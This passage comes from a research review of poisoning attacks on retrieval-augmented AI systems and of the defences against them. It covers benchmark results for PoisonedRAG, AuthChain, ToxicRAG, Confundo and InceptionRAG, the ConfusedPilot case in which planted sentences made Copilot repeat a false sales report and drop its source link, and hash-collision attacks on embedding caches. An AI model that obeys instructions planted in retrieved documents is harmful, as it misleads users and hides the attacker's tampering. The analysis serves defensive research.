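With three correct documents for every false one, GPT-4o almost always rejected plain false claims but accepted nearly half of the false claims that came with an endorsement. This seems to conflict with Wan, Wallace and Klein, who found that scientific references did not make a paragraph more convincing. However, their paragraphs argued about contentious questions, whereas AuthChain cites an institution as directly confirming a specific claim. The endorsement also repeats the false answer, so repetition may explain some of the gain.

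AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when three rounds of related discussion came before the question. Chang and colleagues suggest that the discussion may have contained evidence for the correct answer.

ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, presents the false answer as the result of a change. The planted document states that the correct answer was once accepted, describes made-up events that overturned it, and names up to 15 authorities that supposedly support the new answer. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions with four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters).

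These rates come from much smaller corpora. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages relevant to the target questions, plus 100 planted documents, so almost half of the corpus was poisoned. The HotpotQA test used 200 genuine passages and the MS MARCO test 9,139. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the results as measurements on the full corpora.

They also retested the earlier attacks with one document each. The success rates for the same attack differ widely between papers:

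| Attack, one document per question | Tested by Zhang and colleagues | Tested by Chang and colleagues | Tested by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–83% | 25–69% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 84–98% | not tested | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85–97% | not tested | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | not tested | 74–90% | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | not tested | 61–91% |

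Lu and colleagues used different models, a different retriever and stricter scoring, which did not count a success if the system gave the false answer before the attack. But results also differed between more similar tests. Zhang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both tested PoisonedRAG with a single planted text, using GPT-4o, Contriever, five retrieved passages and MS MARCO questions. The attack succeeded on 61% of questions in Zhang and colleagues' test and 25% in Chang and colleagues'.

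ToxicRAG's lead is also uncertain. On Natural Questions, it beat the best earlier attack by 5 to 9 percentage points and succeeded on 88% of questions with Llama 3 8B. In a later experiment with the same model, retriever and stated settings, it succeeded on 71%. Lu and colleagues report single runs without error margins, and they may not have tested the attacks on the same questions.

The results suggest that ranking a planted document first isn't enough for an attack to succeed. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions in the PoisonedRAG test, but the attack succeeded on at most 46%. In the ToxicRAG test, a planted document ranked first for 47% of questions, yet the attack succeeded on at least 86%. The first-place figures include documents planted for other questions, so they only roughly measure how well each attack's own document ranked.

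Researchers disagree about whether a planted document should mention the correct answer, since doing so might prompt the model to rely on what it learned in training. *DenialRAG* names the correct answer despite this risk and immediately explains why it should be rejected. In tests on eight models, which included comparisons with four earlier single-document attacks, success depended strongly on the method of persuasion. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) instead tries to change the answer without openly disputing the correct one.

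### A false sales report in Microsoft's Copilot

All of these experiments used systems the researchers built themselves. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from their company's files. The attacker is an employee who can create and share documents but has no access to the victim's other files and does not alter the victim's prompts.

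In one example, a regional manager writes a report showing that jacket sales rose in every part of the region and recommending expansion. A saleswoman who wants to sabotage the business shares a similar report stating that sales fell and recommending that the company leave the region. The sales director then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

The false report did not work on its own, because Copilot's answer described both reports, named their authors and linked to both files. The director would see that the reports contradicted each other and could find out who had written the false one.

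This failure fits the results on benchmark questions. The false report met both of PoisonedRAG's conditions, since it was retrieved and Copilot repeated its claims. But there was also one true report, and nothing suggested that the false one deserved more trust. An attacker could add more false reports to outnumber the true one, as PoisonedRAG does, or claim authority, as AuthChain does. The attacker wouldn't need either if the company had no true report on the subject, since Jeripity Venkata's tests suggest that a single uncontradicted claim is usually enough. Private facts that only one document records may therefore be easier targets than the well-documented facts in most benchmarks.

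RoyChowdhury and colleagues made the attack work by adding a sentence to the false report stating that the report took precedence over all other documents and that no others should be cited. Copilot then described the false report and did not mention the true one. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report.

When the false report included a request not to cite it, supposedly for privacy reasons, Copilot also left out the link to it. The director then had no source to check and no sign of the saleswoman's involvement. When the report was also labeled confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question at all, so the false document made the true one unavailable too.

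These additions are partly instructions, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the attack to the lack of a clear separation between instructions and data in the prompt. A model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved text might resist them. But one of the alternative wordings RoyChowdhury and colleagues list is the claim that the report has the newest information and that other information is outdated. CorruptRAG uses a similar claim, which the detector for planted instructions usually missed. A legitimate document might also include such a claim when a policy changes.

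The evidence from Copilot is less detailed than that from benchmarks because RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't report how often the attacks succeeded. They show example conversations and measure how long each attack took to affect the answers. They put between 100 and 500 honest documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and added false ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. The claim of precedence began to affect answers after 74 seconds in the smallest test and 406 seconds in the largest. They attribute the longer delays to Copilot having more documents to index and retrieve.

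### Answers from a deleted document

Copilot answers from an index of company data that Microsoft describes as both lexical and semantic. Like other indexed copies, the copies in this index can remain after the original files are deleted.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested this by deleting documents and then repeating the same question until the answer changed. Copilot kept using a false report for an average of 42 seconds after they deleted the file, and for 74 seconds when they removed the false text but kept the file. It used genuine documents for longer, 164 seconds after they deleted the file and 183 seconds after they removed the text. Copilot could also write new documents from text removed from a file, but not from completely deleted files.

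In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' example, Copilot repeated the false sales figures after the saleswoman had deleted her report. The link in the answer led to an error page, so the director could not open the source or easily find its author. The answer omitted the true report, although the deleted one had contained no statement that it took precedence. The researchers do not explain why Copilot had shown both reports in the first attempt but not in this one.

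The same delay can expose confidential information. If someone shares a private file by mistake and quickly withdraws it, Copilot may already have indexed the contents and can include them in an answer.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to periodic indexing, which makes answers faster and cheaper than they would be if the index were rebuilt after every change. They suggest checking retrieved documents for suspicious text, for example with Microsoft's Prompt Shield, but warn that even an accurate detector will miss some attacks. They do not report a response or fix from Microsoft, so it is unclear whether the attacks still work on current versions of Copilot.

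A 42-second window gives the attacker little time, because someone has to ask the right question before the index updates. But the false information can last much longer if an employee believes Copilot's answer and saves it in a new document, which Copilot may then index and use to answer other people's questions. The attacker can delete the original report, and the copy will remain under the employee's name.

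## Poisoning tested in realistic pipelines and against defences, 2024 to 2026

In most tests of PoisonedRAG and its successors, each planted text is indexed as one short passage. Real systems split uploaded documents into chunks first, and the attacker doesn't control where the splits fall. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how chunking affects four earlier attacks. Their attacker hides one text per question inside a longer document. The system splits documents into chunks of 128 tokens and gives the model the three best matches.

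When Llama 3 8B answered questions about the Harry Potter novels, AuthChain had the highest success rate of the four attacks, at 54%. The averages originally reported for AuthChain were 78% to 87%. Those tests used other models and datasets, so chunking probably explains only part of the gap, but some of the earlier attacks did improve when Hu and colleagues made the chunks larger.

Text length is one likely reason. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words, or roughly 140 tokens, so a typical one doesn't fit in a 128-token chunk. If the cuts fall at random, a 40-token text gets split about 30% of the time (39 positions out of 128). Overlapping chunks remove much of this accidental protection. With OpenAI's default of 800-token chunks that overlap by 400, any text of up to 400 tokens stays whole in at least one chunk, though the unrelated text around it can still weaken its match with the question.

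Hu and colleagues then trained an attack for these conditions. They fine-tuned a small language model to write planted texts of at most 40 tokens, and scored each attempt in a simulated RAG system. The score R rises if the text gets retrieved, produces the false answer, still works when the question is worded differently, and reads fluently. To rehearse chunking, the training cuts each text at a random point and counts the better piece:

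max( R(first piece), R(second piece) )

The model therefore learns to write texts in which either piece is enough for the attack to work. This attack, also called Confundo, succeeded on 88% of the same questions. Without the training for document processing and rewording, it succeeded on 59%, so that training accounts for most of its lead over AuthChain.

Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success rate by 7%, while the earlier attacks lost a further 40% to 50%. PoisonedRAG had seemed much less sensitive to wording in its original tests, but in those tests the attacker planted five texts per question. Confundo's success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across several answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the simulated system used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

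Hu and colleagues also suggest using the method to protect websites from scraping. They put generated text into the source code of an invented academic's home page, where browsers don't display it. A RAG system built from the page could then answer only 2 of 40 questions it had previously answered correctly. Someone who reviews web pages in a browser before they are indexed would miss such text.

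### Reranking, keyword search and corpus size

With a reranker added, Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time and AuthChain 55%. Rerankers score passages by relevance, and the poisoned texts are relevant to the question. Hu and colleagues add that reordering the passages has little effect on the answer once the planted one is in the prompt.

Confundo's texts also reached the results almost every time with BM25 keyword search and with an open-source hybrid search engine. The optimised gibberish of 2023 had never succeeded against BM25, but Confundo's texts repeat words from the question, which raises their rank in keyword search. Hybrid search may therefore stop strings of unrelated words but not readable text from an attacker who can guess the question.

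A larger corpus seems to offer little protection, since PoisonedRAG still worked on nearly every question when Zou and colleagues used 21 million chunks. Millions of extra passages on other subjects don't raise the score a planted text has to beat, but a few more good passages about the same question can.

### How much the design of the system matters

RAGSTRESS compared different models in one pipeline. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, did the reverse in May 2026 and compared four designs that all used GPT-5-mini:

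- Vanilla RAG puts the top ten passages into a single prompt.
- Agentic RAG lets the model search repeatedly, reword its searches and open individual documents.
- MADAM-RAG gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate for several rounds, and a further copy writes the final answer.
- A recursive language model (RLM) receives every passage from each Wikipedia article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes code to search and compare them, and can call itself on parts of the material.

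The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions and a corpus of 2.68 million passages, with one planted document per question. One attack used a false passage with nothing added to help it rank. The other used the prose version of CorruptRAG, which calls the correct answer outdated. The attack columns below count only questions that the design answered correctly when nothing was planted.

| Design | Accuracy, nothing planted | Success of plain false passage, when retrieved | Success of CorruptRAG |
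|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| RLM | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The spread of nearly 58 percentage points is larger than the effect of many dedicated defences. Korn cites an earlier benchmark in which paraphrasing lowered CorruptRAG's success rate only from 88% to 83%, and a perplexity filter had no effect.

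CorruptRAG's advantage over the plain passage came mostly from its more persuasive wording. Vanilla RAG retrieved the plain passage for about 61.5% of questions and CorruptRAG's for nearly all. But when Korn looked only at questions where the system had retrieved both, CorruptRAG's wording still raised the attack's success rate by 32 percentage points for vanilla RAG and 30 for agentic RAG. When agentic RAG gave a wrong answer, it repeated telltale phrases from the attack 63% of the time, compared with 34% for vanilla RAG.

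The RLM's result is hard to interpret because the one false passage was among about 2,600 others instead of nine. The result may reflect the additional unpoisoned evidence rather than better reasoning, and Korn's design can't separate the two. The RLM was also slow, with a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for agentic RAG and 6.4 for vanilla RAG. MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when nothing was planted, though Korn warns that this may be partly due to the reimplementation.

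Korn kept only questions for which the retriever had found a correct passage in the top ten results. For these questions, an agent that searches again can find accurate evidence that contradicts the false document. But if the only file about laptop returns is false, a second search will find the same file.

### Filtering out suspicious passages

A filter removes suspicious retrieved passages before the model sees them. FilterRAG measures each passage's keyword density and discards the outliers, a method suited to detecting PoisonedRAG's texts because they repeat the question. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested FilterRAG with Gemini 2.0 Flash and two planted texts per question, in a window of ten passages. FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32.3% to 3.4% on Natural Questions and from 76.2% to 11.6% on HotpotQA, but only from 51.3% to 37.0% on MS MARCO.

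Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, combined filtering with a second search:

1. The retriever returns five passages, and the system scores how much each one's wording overlaps with the question. It discards passages with very little overlap and those with suspiciously much. The model then answers the question from each remaining passage alone.
2. For each of these candidate answers, the model writes a new search query. The system runs the queries, leaves out the passages that produced the candidates, and filters the new results.
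3. The model extracts well-supported claims from the new passages, writes down what it already knows about the question, and answers from both.

Wei and colleagues attacked this system with a random mixture of texts from PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and a third method that optimises text for the retriever. Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from each dataset. With five planted documents per question, ShieldRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 64% to 5% on Natural Questions, from 66% to 10% on MS MARCO and from 88% to 14% on HotpotQA. Three later runs on HotpotQA gave rates of 17% to 20%. With nothing planted, accuracy did not fall, and on Natural Questions it rose from 79% to 87%.

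Some of this protection comes from the model's memory. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 81% of the Natural Questions items without any documents. In one example, the passages that ShieldRAG kept did not state how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had, and the model answered correctly from memory alone. When Wei and colleagues removed the step in which the model writes down its knowledge, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 14%. The model cannot rely on memory for private information, such as a firm's internal return policy.

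The second search also works better because the attacker plants few documents. Five are enough to fill the first search, but ShieldRAG then excludes those it drew candidate answers from. Allowing these documents back into the second search raised the attack's success rate from 5% to 19%. An attacker with ten documents might be able to fill both searches, but Wei and colleagues never planted more than five.

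ShieldRAG was tested against an attacker who knew the filter's thresholds and rewrote the documents to pass. On HotpotQA, the average number of planted documents that survived the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 out of five, but the attack's success rate rose only from 20% to 27%. The later stages evidently stopped many of the attacks that got through the filter. ShieldRAG needs about nine model calls per question and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary RAG.

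### Voting passage by passage

Isolation limits how much any one passage can influence the answer, so unlike a filter, it does not have to recognise planted passages. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues released in 2024, has the model respond to each passage separately, then combines the responses by their keywords or as the text is generated. It can guarantee a robust result if the number of planted passages stays below a limit.

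A simple majority vote shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose the system retrieves k honest passages, and the model answers from each one alone. The correct answer gets a votes and its strongest rival gets b. An attacker then plants m passages that enter the top k. Because k is fixed, they push out m honest ones. In the worst case, every passage they push out had voted for the correct answer, and every planted one votes for the rival:

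a′ = a − m and b′ = b + m

a′ − b′ = (a − b) − 2m

The correct answer therefore wins whenever its original lead, a − b, is greater than 2m. Suppose that, of ten passages, eight support the correct answer, one supports a wrong answer and one gives no answer, so the lead is 7. Three planted passages can reduce the vote to 5 to 4, but it takes four to make the wrong answer win, 5 to 4.

An operator can use this result without knowing the original vote. If at most m of the retrieved passages are planted and the leading answer is ahead by more than 2m, a vote among the honest passages alone would have given the same answer. The operator must still assume a value for m, and the vote protects whatever answer the honest passages support, even an outdated one.

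The guarantee offers little protection when few passages contain the answer. If one genuine passage gives the return period and the other nine don't mention it, the correct answer leads by only one vote. A single planted passage can tie the vote, or win it by displacing the genuine one. An operator could require a larger lead, but the system would then refuse to answer this question even without an attack.

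This situation is also common in the benchmarks, since most of the Natural Questions queries that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked had fewer than three supporting passages. A lead of two votes to none is exactly 2m for m = 1, so one planted passage can still force a tie.

Wei and colleagues' tests of RobustRAG are consistent with this arithmetic. On Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages and Llama 3.1 8B, attacks using one planted document succeeded 15% of the time against RobustRAG and 22% against an undefended system. With three planted documents, the rates were 40% with RobustRAG and 41% without it. Isolation also prevents the model from combining facts from different passages. With GPT-4o and no planted documents, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 81% to 43%.

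### Aggregating before the model answers

RobustRAG is slow because it calls the model repeatedly, so *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does the aggregation before the language model is called. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and represents each group by joining its three embeddings. It then looks for the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups. It averages that group's embeddings, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the result to the model.

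The method relies on a majority of groups containing no planted passage. For K retrieved passages, groups of n, and m planted passages, this requires

C(K − m, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With K = 8 and n = 3, one planted passage leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is a majority. Two leave only 20. At these settings the condition therefore holds for a single planted passage.

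Tan and colleagues tested a poisoning rate of 20%, or between one and two passages out of eight. With Mistral 7B, PRA-RAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 46% to 1%, while RobustRAG reduced it to 9%. With GPT-5-mini, neither PoisonedRAG nor CorruptRAG succeeded on more than 9% of questions in any of the three datasets. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per answer, compared with 26 to 27 seconds for RobustRAG.

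PRA-RAG's effect on accuracy is harder to judge. On Natural Questions with nothing planted, Mistral 7B scored 60% with the defence and 61% without it. GPT-5-mini scored 51% with PRA-RAG and 92% in Korn's vanilla design, but Korn had selected questions for which the retriever found a correct passage.

PRA-RAG's mathematical guarantee limits only the angle by which planted passages can move the averaged embedding, and a small movement could still change what the model writes. The limits are also loose. In the PoisonedRAG tests they averaged between 0.93 and 1.91, depending on the model and dataset. If these are radians, as the definition of the distance implies, they correspond to 53 to 109 degrees, where 90 degrees means no similarity at all. The low attack success rates are therefore better evidence for PRA-RAG than the guarantee is.

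### Claims that no single document makes

Filters that judge passages one at a time can catch an attack only if at least one passage looks wrong on its own. InceptionRAG splits the false claim between two documents. In the laptop example, one document might say that tablets can be returned within 90 days, and the other that laptops follow the same rule as tablets. Neither document gives a return period for laptops, but a model that reads both can work out the attacker's answer.

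Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, again with two planted documents in a window of ten. AVFilter looks for abnormal patterns in the model's attention, ReliabilityRAG for contradictions between passages, and RAGForensics asks a language model to judge the passages. The table gives each attack's success rate:

| Filter | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
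|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 88.0% |
| AVFilter | 16.7% | 72.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| RAGForensics | 9.2% | 48.0% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4% | 40.6% |
| RAGDefender | 1.0% | 28.9% |

InceptionRAG did better than PoisonedRAG against every filter, partly because its success rate without a filter was much higher. Against FilterRAG, splitting the claim clearly helped only on Natural Questions, where about half of InceptionRAG's successful attacks survived, compared with a tenth of PoisonedRAG's. The surviving shares for InceptionRAG and PoisonedRAG were similar on the other two datasets, at 18% and 16% on HotpotQA and 63% and 68% on MS MARCO.

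Much of InceptionRAG's strength also comes from short labels added to its two documents, which present one document as verified and tell the model to connect it with the other. Without these labels, the success rate on Natural Questions was 42.0%. Like the sentences added to the false report in ConfusedPilot, the labels are partly instructions. The attacker tunes them by sending queries to the target system, up to 25 per question in the final stage, and reading its answers. This requires more access than PoisonedRAG's black-box version does.

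The attack depends on the model's ability to reason across passages. It succeeded on 88.0% of the Natural Questions items with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% with the much smaller Llama 2 7B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed a defence, HODOR, around this dependence. The model answers from each document separately, so it never sees both halves of the false claim together, and HODOR takes the majority answer. This reduced the attack's success with every model and dataset they tried, but it also markedly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where correct answers often need two documents as well.

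ShieldRAG might avoid some of that loss because it isolates passages only while collecting candidate answers. But its final stage processes several documents together, so the parts of a split claim could recombine there. No published test has evaluated ShieldRAG against split claims.

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread a false claim more thinly, across five documents per question, with about a fifth of each paragraph given to the claim. One document might present it as background, for example, while another blurs the difference between the right and wrong answers. They ran the attack in 108 configurations, covering two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of databases and two language models.

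A regression over these configurations estimated how much each choice changed the success rate:

| Change to the system | Average effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Retrieve five passages instead of two | +7.6 points |
| Add a second, clean copy of the database | −8.4 points |
| Poison that second copy as well | +11.0 points |
| Use graph-based retrieval instead of keyword search | −6.4 points |
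| Answer with GPT-OSS 120B instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 points |

The second database held the same honest documents as the first, so it helped only by repeating them. When the attacker poisoned both copies, the attack's estimated success rate was 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned database. Replicating a corpus therefore helps only if an upload to one copy does not automatically reach the other.

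Pereira and colleagues did not test the attack against FilterRAG or the other filters. They measured stealth on their own scale, which gives a sentence 45 points out of 100 for stating the false claim outright, so documents designed only to hint at it tend to score low. Passage-by-passage voting might stop the attack if the hints are too weak for the model to reach the false answer from any single document. If each hint is strong enough, five planted documents can fill a window of five, and voting offers no protection.

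Pereira and colleagues found that deeper retrieval helps the attacker, but this may not hold beyond the depths they tested. They retrieved at most five passages, the same as the number of documents they planted for each question. PoisonedRAG's success rate began to fall only beyond that point.

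## Embedding caches and document hashes shared between users, 2023 to 2026

Attacks on a corpus work only if the attacker's own text reaches the model's prompt. A shared embedding cache might instead let an attacker interfere with the retrieval of someone else's document. For example, a company might host support assistants for many shops and keep one embedding cache for all of them. If one shop's upload could store a wrong embedding under the key for another shop's refund policy, the second shop's retriever might stop finding the policy, even though nobody had changed its text.

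Poisoning a shared embedding cache is much harder than it sounds, because an uploader chooses a text but not its vector. The attack works only if two different inputs end up under the same key, which happens more often because of carelessly designed keys than because of broken cryptography.

### How the caches work

LangChain's CacheBackedEmbeddings is a wrapper around an embedding model. When it receives a list of chunks, the code published by LangChain does the following:

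1. It hashes each chunk's text and looks up the resulting keys in a store.
2. If a key is there, it returns the stored vector without running the model.
3. It sends the remaining chunks to the embedding model, stores the new vectors under their keys and returns them.

The cache stores only the vector and no copy of the text, so it can't check whether a vector it finds belongs to the chunk it is looking up. It writes only when a lookup finds nothing, so the first text to use a key determines the vector for every later text with the same key.

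The default hash is SHA-1. The code prints a warning, once per process, that an attacker could craft two inputs with the same key, but that SHA-1 is acceptable for most caches. In May 2026, LangChain's reference page for *from_bytes_store*, the function that sets up the cache, still listed SHA-1 as the default and recommended a stronger hash for new applications. The built-in alternatives are BLAKE2b, SHA-256 and SHA-512. A comment in the code also wrongly recommends xxHash as collision-resistant. xxHash is a fast hash for catching accidental errors and offers no protection against an attacker. LangChain's JavaScript version of the same class uses SHA-256.

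Operators can add a namespace, which the cache puts in front of the hash. LangChain's documentation presents the namespace as a way to separate embedding models, not users, and suggests using the model's name, since two models give the same text different vectors. The namespace is empty by default, so two customers whose documents pass through the same store share entries unless the operator gives them different namespaces.

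RavenDB, a document database that can embed its own contents, keeps a single cache collection in each database. According to RavenDB's *The Embedding Collections*, each entry's key combines an identifier for the provider and model with a hash of the text. The collection stores embeddings of both documents and search terms, so a user can create an entry just by searching. Entries expire, but searches that use an entry extend its life, and edits to the source document can too, so a frequently used entry may last indefinitely.

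According to Pimcore's *Caching*, the platform, which manages product data and web content, makes its cache key by hashing the name the operator gave the model configuration, a version label and the exact text.

| Cache | What the key contains | Hash function | Embeddings of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain for Python | Optional label, hash of the text | SHA-1 by default | Not cached unless the operator turns this on |
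| LangChain for JavaScript | Optional label, hash of the text | SHA-256 | Not cached |
| RavenDB | Provider and model, hash of the text | Not named | In the same collection as documents |
| Pimcore | Hash of the configuration name, version label and text | Not named | In a separate cache for 24 hours |

None of these keys includes the user by default. When two users upload the same chunk, the second receives the vector computed for the first. The embedding model would have produced the same vector for both, so sharing it doesn't harm the second user's search results. If an attacker uploads an exact copy of the shop's refund policy before the shop does, the only effect is that the shop's upload needs less computation.

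### Crafting two texts with the same key

An attacker might instead write two different texts with the same key, embed one of them, and wait for the victim's system to process the other. LangChain's default makes such a pair easier to find than SHA-1 alone would. The code doesn't use the SHA-1 hash directly. It converts the hash to a version-5 UUID, a standard identifier of 128 bits:

h = SHA-1(text)

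u = first 128 bits of SHA-1(constant + h), with 6 bits overwritten

key = namespace + u

The six overwritten bits mark the UUID's version and format and are the same in every key. The other 122 bits depend on the text, compared with 160 in h. By the birthday argument, an attacker needs to hash around 2^(122/2) = 2⁶¹ texts to find two with the same key, and 2.7 billion billion for an even chance of finding them. With all 160 bits, the same search would take about half a million times as many texts.

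Attackers could already find SHA-1 collisions faster than by brute force. Leurent and Peyrin estimated in 2020 that finding one took 2^61.2 SHA-1 computations, or $11,000 of rented graphics processors. They estimated 2^63.4 computations and $45,000 if the attacker wanted to choose freely how both texts began. Gutmann's higher figure of $75,000 is for the computation Leurent and Peyrin actually ran.

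Texts made with this shortcut would be awkward to pass off as documents. In their slides, Leurent and Peyrin describe the blocks that produce the collision as "garbage", and an ordinary collision contains two such blocks of 64 bytes each. LangChain hashes text in UTF-8, and 128 random bytes have about a 1 in 10³² chance of being valid UTF-8. Collision blocks aren't random, so this doesn't rule out valid ones, but the attacker would have to meet a demanding extra condition.

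A search for matching UUIDs avoids this problem because the attacker can hash any text. They could write two readable pages and vary a reference number at the end of each. Each attempt takes about three runs of SHA-1's core function, one for the end of the text and two for the UUID, so the whole search takes nearly 2⁶³ runs. At Leurent and Peyrin's prices, that is very roughly $35,000, excluding the cost of coordinating the machines. The conversion to a UUID therefore makes readable collisions affordable for a well-funded attacker.

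Suppose an attacker can create two texts with the same cache key and has an account that shares a shop's embedding cache. The attacker first uses the account to embed a string of gibberish optimised to match many refund questions. They then publish an ordinary-looking page that gives a false return period and has the same key as the gibberish. If the shop's system ingests the page, it finds the key in the cache and stores the page with the gibberish's vector. The page then ranks well for refund questions without containing a repeated question or unnatural wording that a filter might catch.

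But the attack works only if the shop's system ingests a page that the attacker wrote. An attacker who can arrange that could put the expected question on the page, which takes no effort and usually gets the page retrieved. The collision matters only where the operator strictly screens uploaded text but shares the cache with people whose text it doesn't screen.

### Matching a document that someone else wrote

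To corrupt the entry for a refund policy that the shop wrote, the attacker needs a second preimage, a different text with the same key as the policy. Leurent and Peyrin's shortcut does not help because it requires the attacker to write both texts. With 122 bits, the search takes about 2¹²² attempts. That is 2⁶¹ times the work of finding a collision, or more than two billion billion collision searches at roughly $35,000 each. Corrupting any one of a million documents would still take about 2¹⁰² attempts.

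The attacker would also have to act before the cache holds the correct vector for the policy, because any later upload with the same key receives that vector and changes nothing. They would need to know the policy's exact text before anyone embeds it, or wait for the entry to expire. Even then, the retriever may search a separate index that already contains the correct vector, in which case the damage would appear only when the operator next rebuilt that index from the cache.

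A comment in LangChain's code suggests that collisions may not be a problem for cached embeddings. That is true for documents the attacker didn't write, even with SHA-1, but it would not be if the cache used a weak hash function like xxHash. Weak functions of that kind allowed the attacks on vLLM's cache of model states.

### Keys that leave something out

An attacker can make two keys collide without cryptanalysis if the key omits something that affects the stored value. The clearest recorded case involves chunk identifiers, not cached embeddings. LlamaIndex's DocugamiReader, which loads documents processed by the Docugami service, identified each chunk by an MD5 hash. Miggo's *CVE 2025 6211* traces the flaw to a function that hashed only the chunk's text, so chunks with identical text got the same identifier.

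Suppose a shop's manual has the line "Returns accepted within 30 days" under both laptops and phones. Affected versions of LlamaIndex would give both chunks the same identifier because their text is identical, so one would overwrite the other. NIST's *CVE-2025-6211 Detail* (2025) lists the possible consequences as lost legally important content, broken links between parent and child chunks, and inaccurate answers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6211* (2025) rates the severity as medium, at 6.5. LlamaIndex fixed the problem in version 0.12.41 of its main package and version 0.3.1 of the separate reader package.

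The hashed inputs were identical, so SHA-256 would also have given them the same identifier. The flaw is described in both databases as a hash collision, but MD5's well-known weakness did not cause it. The published descriptions concern accidental data loss, not an attack by one user on another. But if several users shared a store with this flaw, anyone who copied a sentence from a public document might have been able to overwrite the original chunk and its metadata.

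Some embedding models process queries and documents differently, for instance by adding a different prefix to each. But if an operator configures LangChain to store query embeddings in the document cache, a query and a document with the same text share a key. An attacker could then upload a short file containing only a question that customers often ask, and the cache would store its document embedding. When a customer later typed exactly the same words, the system would search with that embedding instead of a query embedding.

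This is the closest the code comes to confirming the original claim, because an ordinary upload changes the embedding another user receives. It requires a setting that is off by default, a model that embeds queries differently from documents, and an upload that arrives before anyone has asked the question. The effect could be small, because the two embeddings represent the same words. I inferred this from the code and found no published test of it. Pimcore avoids the problem by keeping query embeddings in a separate cache.

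Pimcore documents a gap in its cache key, which contains the name the operator gave the model configuration but not the model, the provider or the address of the service. If an operator switches to another model under the same name, old entries still match. A difference in vector length causes an error, but if the lengths are the same, the index silently mixes vectors from two unrelated spaces. Pimcore warns that the only symptom is "confidently wrong results". Operators have to change the version label themselves to make the old vectors unreachable. An ordinary uploader can't trigger this problem, which results from an operator's mistake.

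Other shortcuts would be easier to exploit. If a cache hashed only the first 1,000 characters of each chunk but embedded all of it, an attacker could copy the opening of a public document, change the rest and upload the altered version before anyone uploaded the original. Late chunking would create a similar weakness if the key covered only the chunk, because the first person to upload a passage could influence its embedding for everyone else by choosing the surrounding text. None of the four caches compared above uses either design.

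### What a wrong vector can do

A wrong vector changes which questions retrieve a chunk, but not the chunk's text. Suppose the question about returning a laptop has the vector (1, 0), the current policy has (0.8, 0.6) and a page about parking should have (0, 1). If the parking page is given (0.96, 0.28) by mistake, its score rises from 0 to 0.96, above the policy's 0.8. With k = 1, the model receives only the parking page. It might say it can't find the return period, or guess, but its prompt doesn't contain the attacker's 90 days.

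An attacker can do more harm if the corpus already contains a wrong answer, but still can't choose an answer that no document contains. For example, a misplaced vector could cause an old policy to rank above the current one, and the model would then quote a genuine but outdated document.

An error in a cached query embedding would change the score of every chunk for anyone who asks the question in the same words, while an error in a document embedding would affect only one chunk. RavenDB's documentation describes one collection for both kinds of embedding, so corrupting it could have either effect.

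*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes *black holes* in embedding space, which an attacker creates by inserting vectors near the centres of groups of existing ones. The inserted vectors then turn up in the results for many queries. This requires direct access to the database, because an ordinary uploader can't insert arbitrary vectors. When the attacker had a copy of only 10% of the database to plan from, the attack scored 61.9% on HotpotQA by the paper's measure for the top ten results. Deleting legitimate vectors made the attack slightly more effective, because fewer of them remained near the planted ones.

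According to the paper, rebuilding the index did not weaken the attack, but embedding the whole corpus again with a new model removed the planted vectors. If the corrupted vectors are in the embedding cache, though, processing the documents again with the *same* model may restore them. Pimcore's ordinary index rebuild reuses cached vectors in this way, and the company provides a separate command that ignores the cache and overwrites its entries. An operator may also need to purge the cache after deleting a document. Copilot, similarly, briefly kept answering from a deleted report that was still in its index.

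### Discarding duplicates

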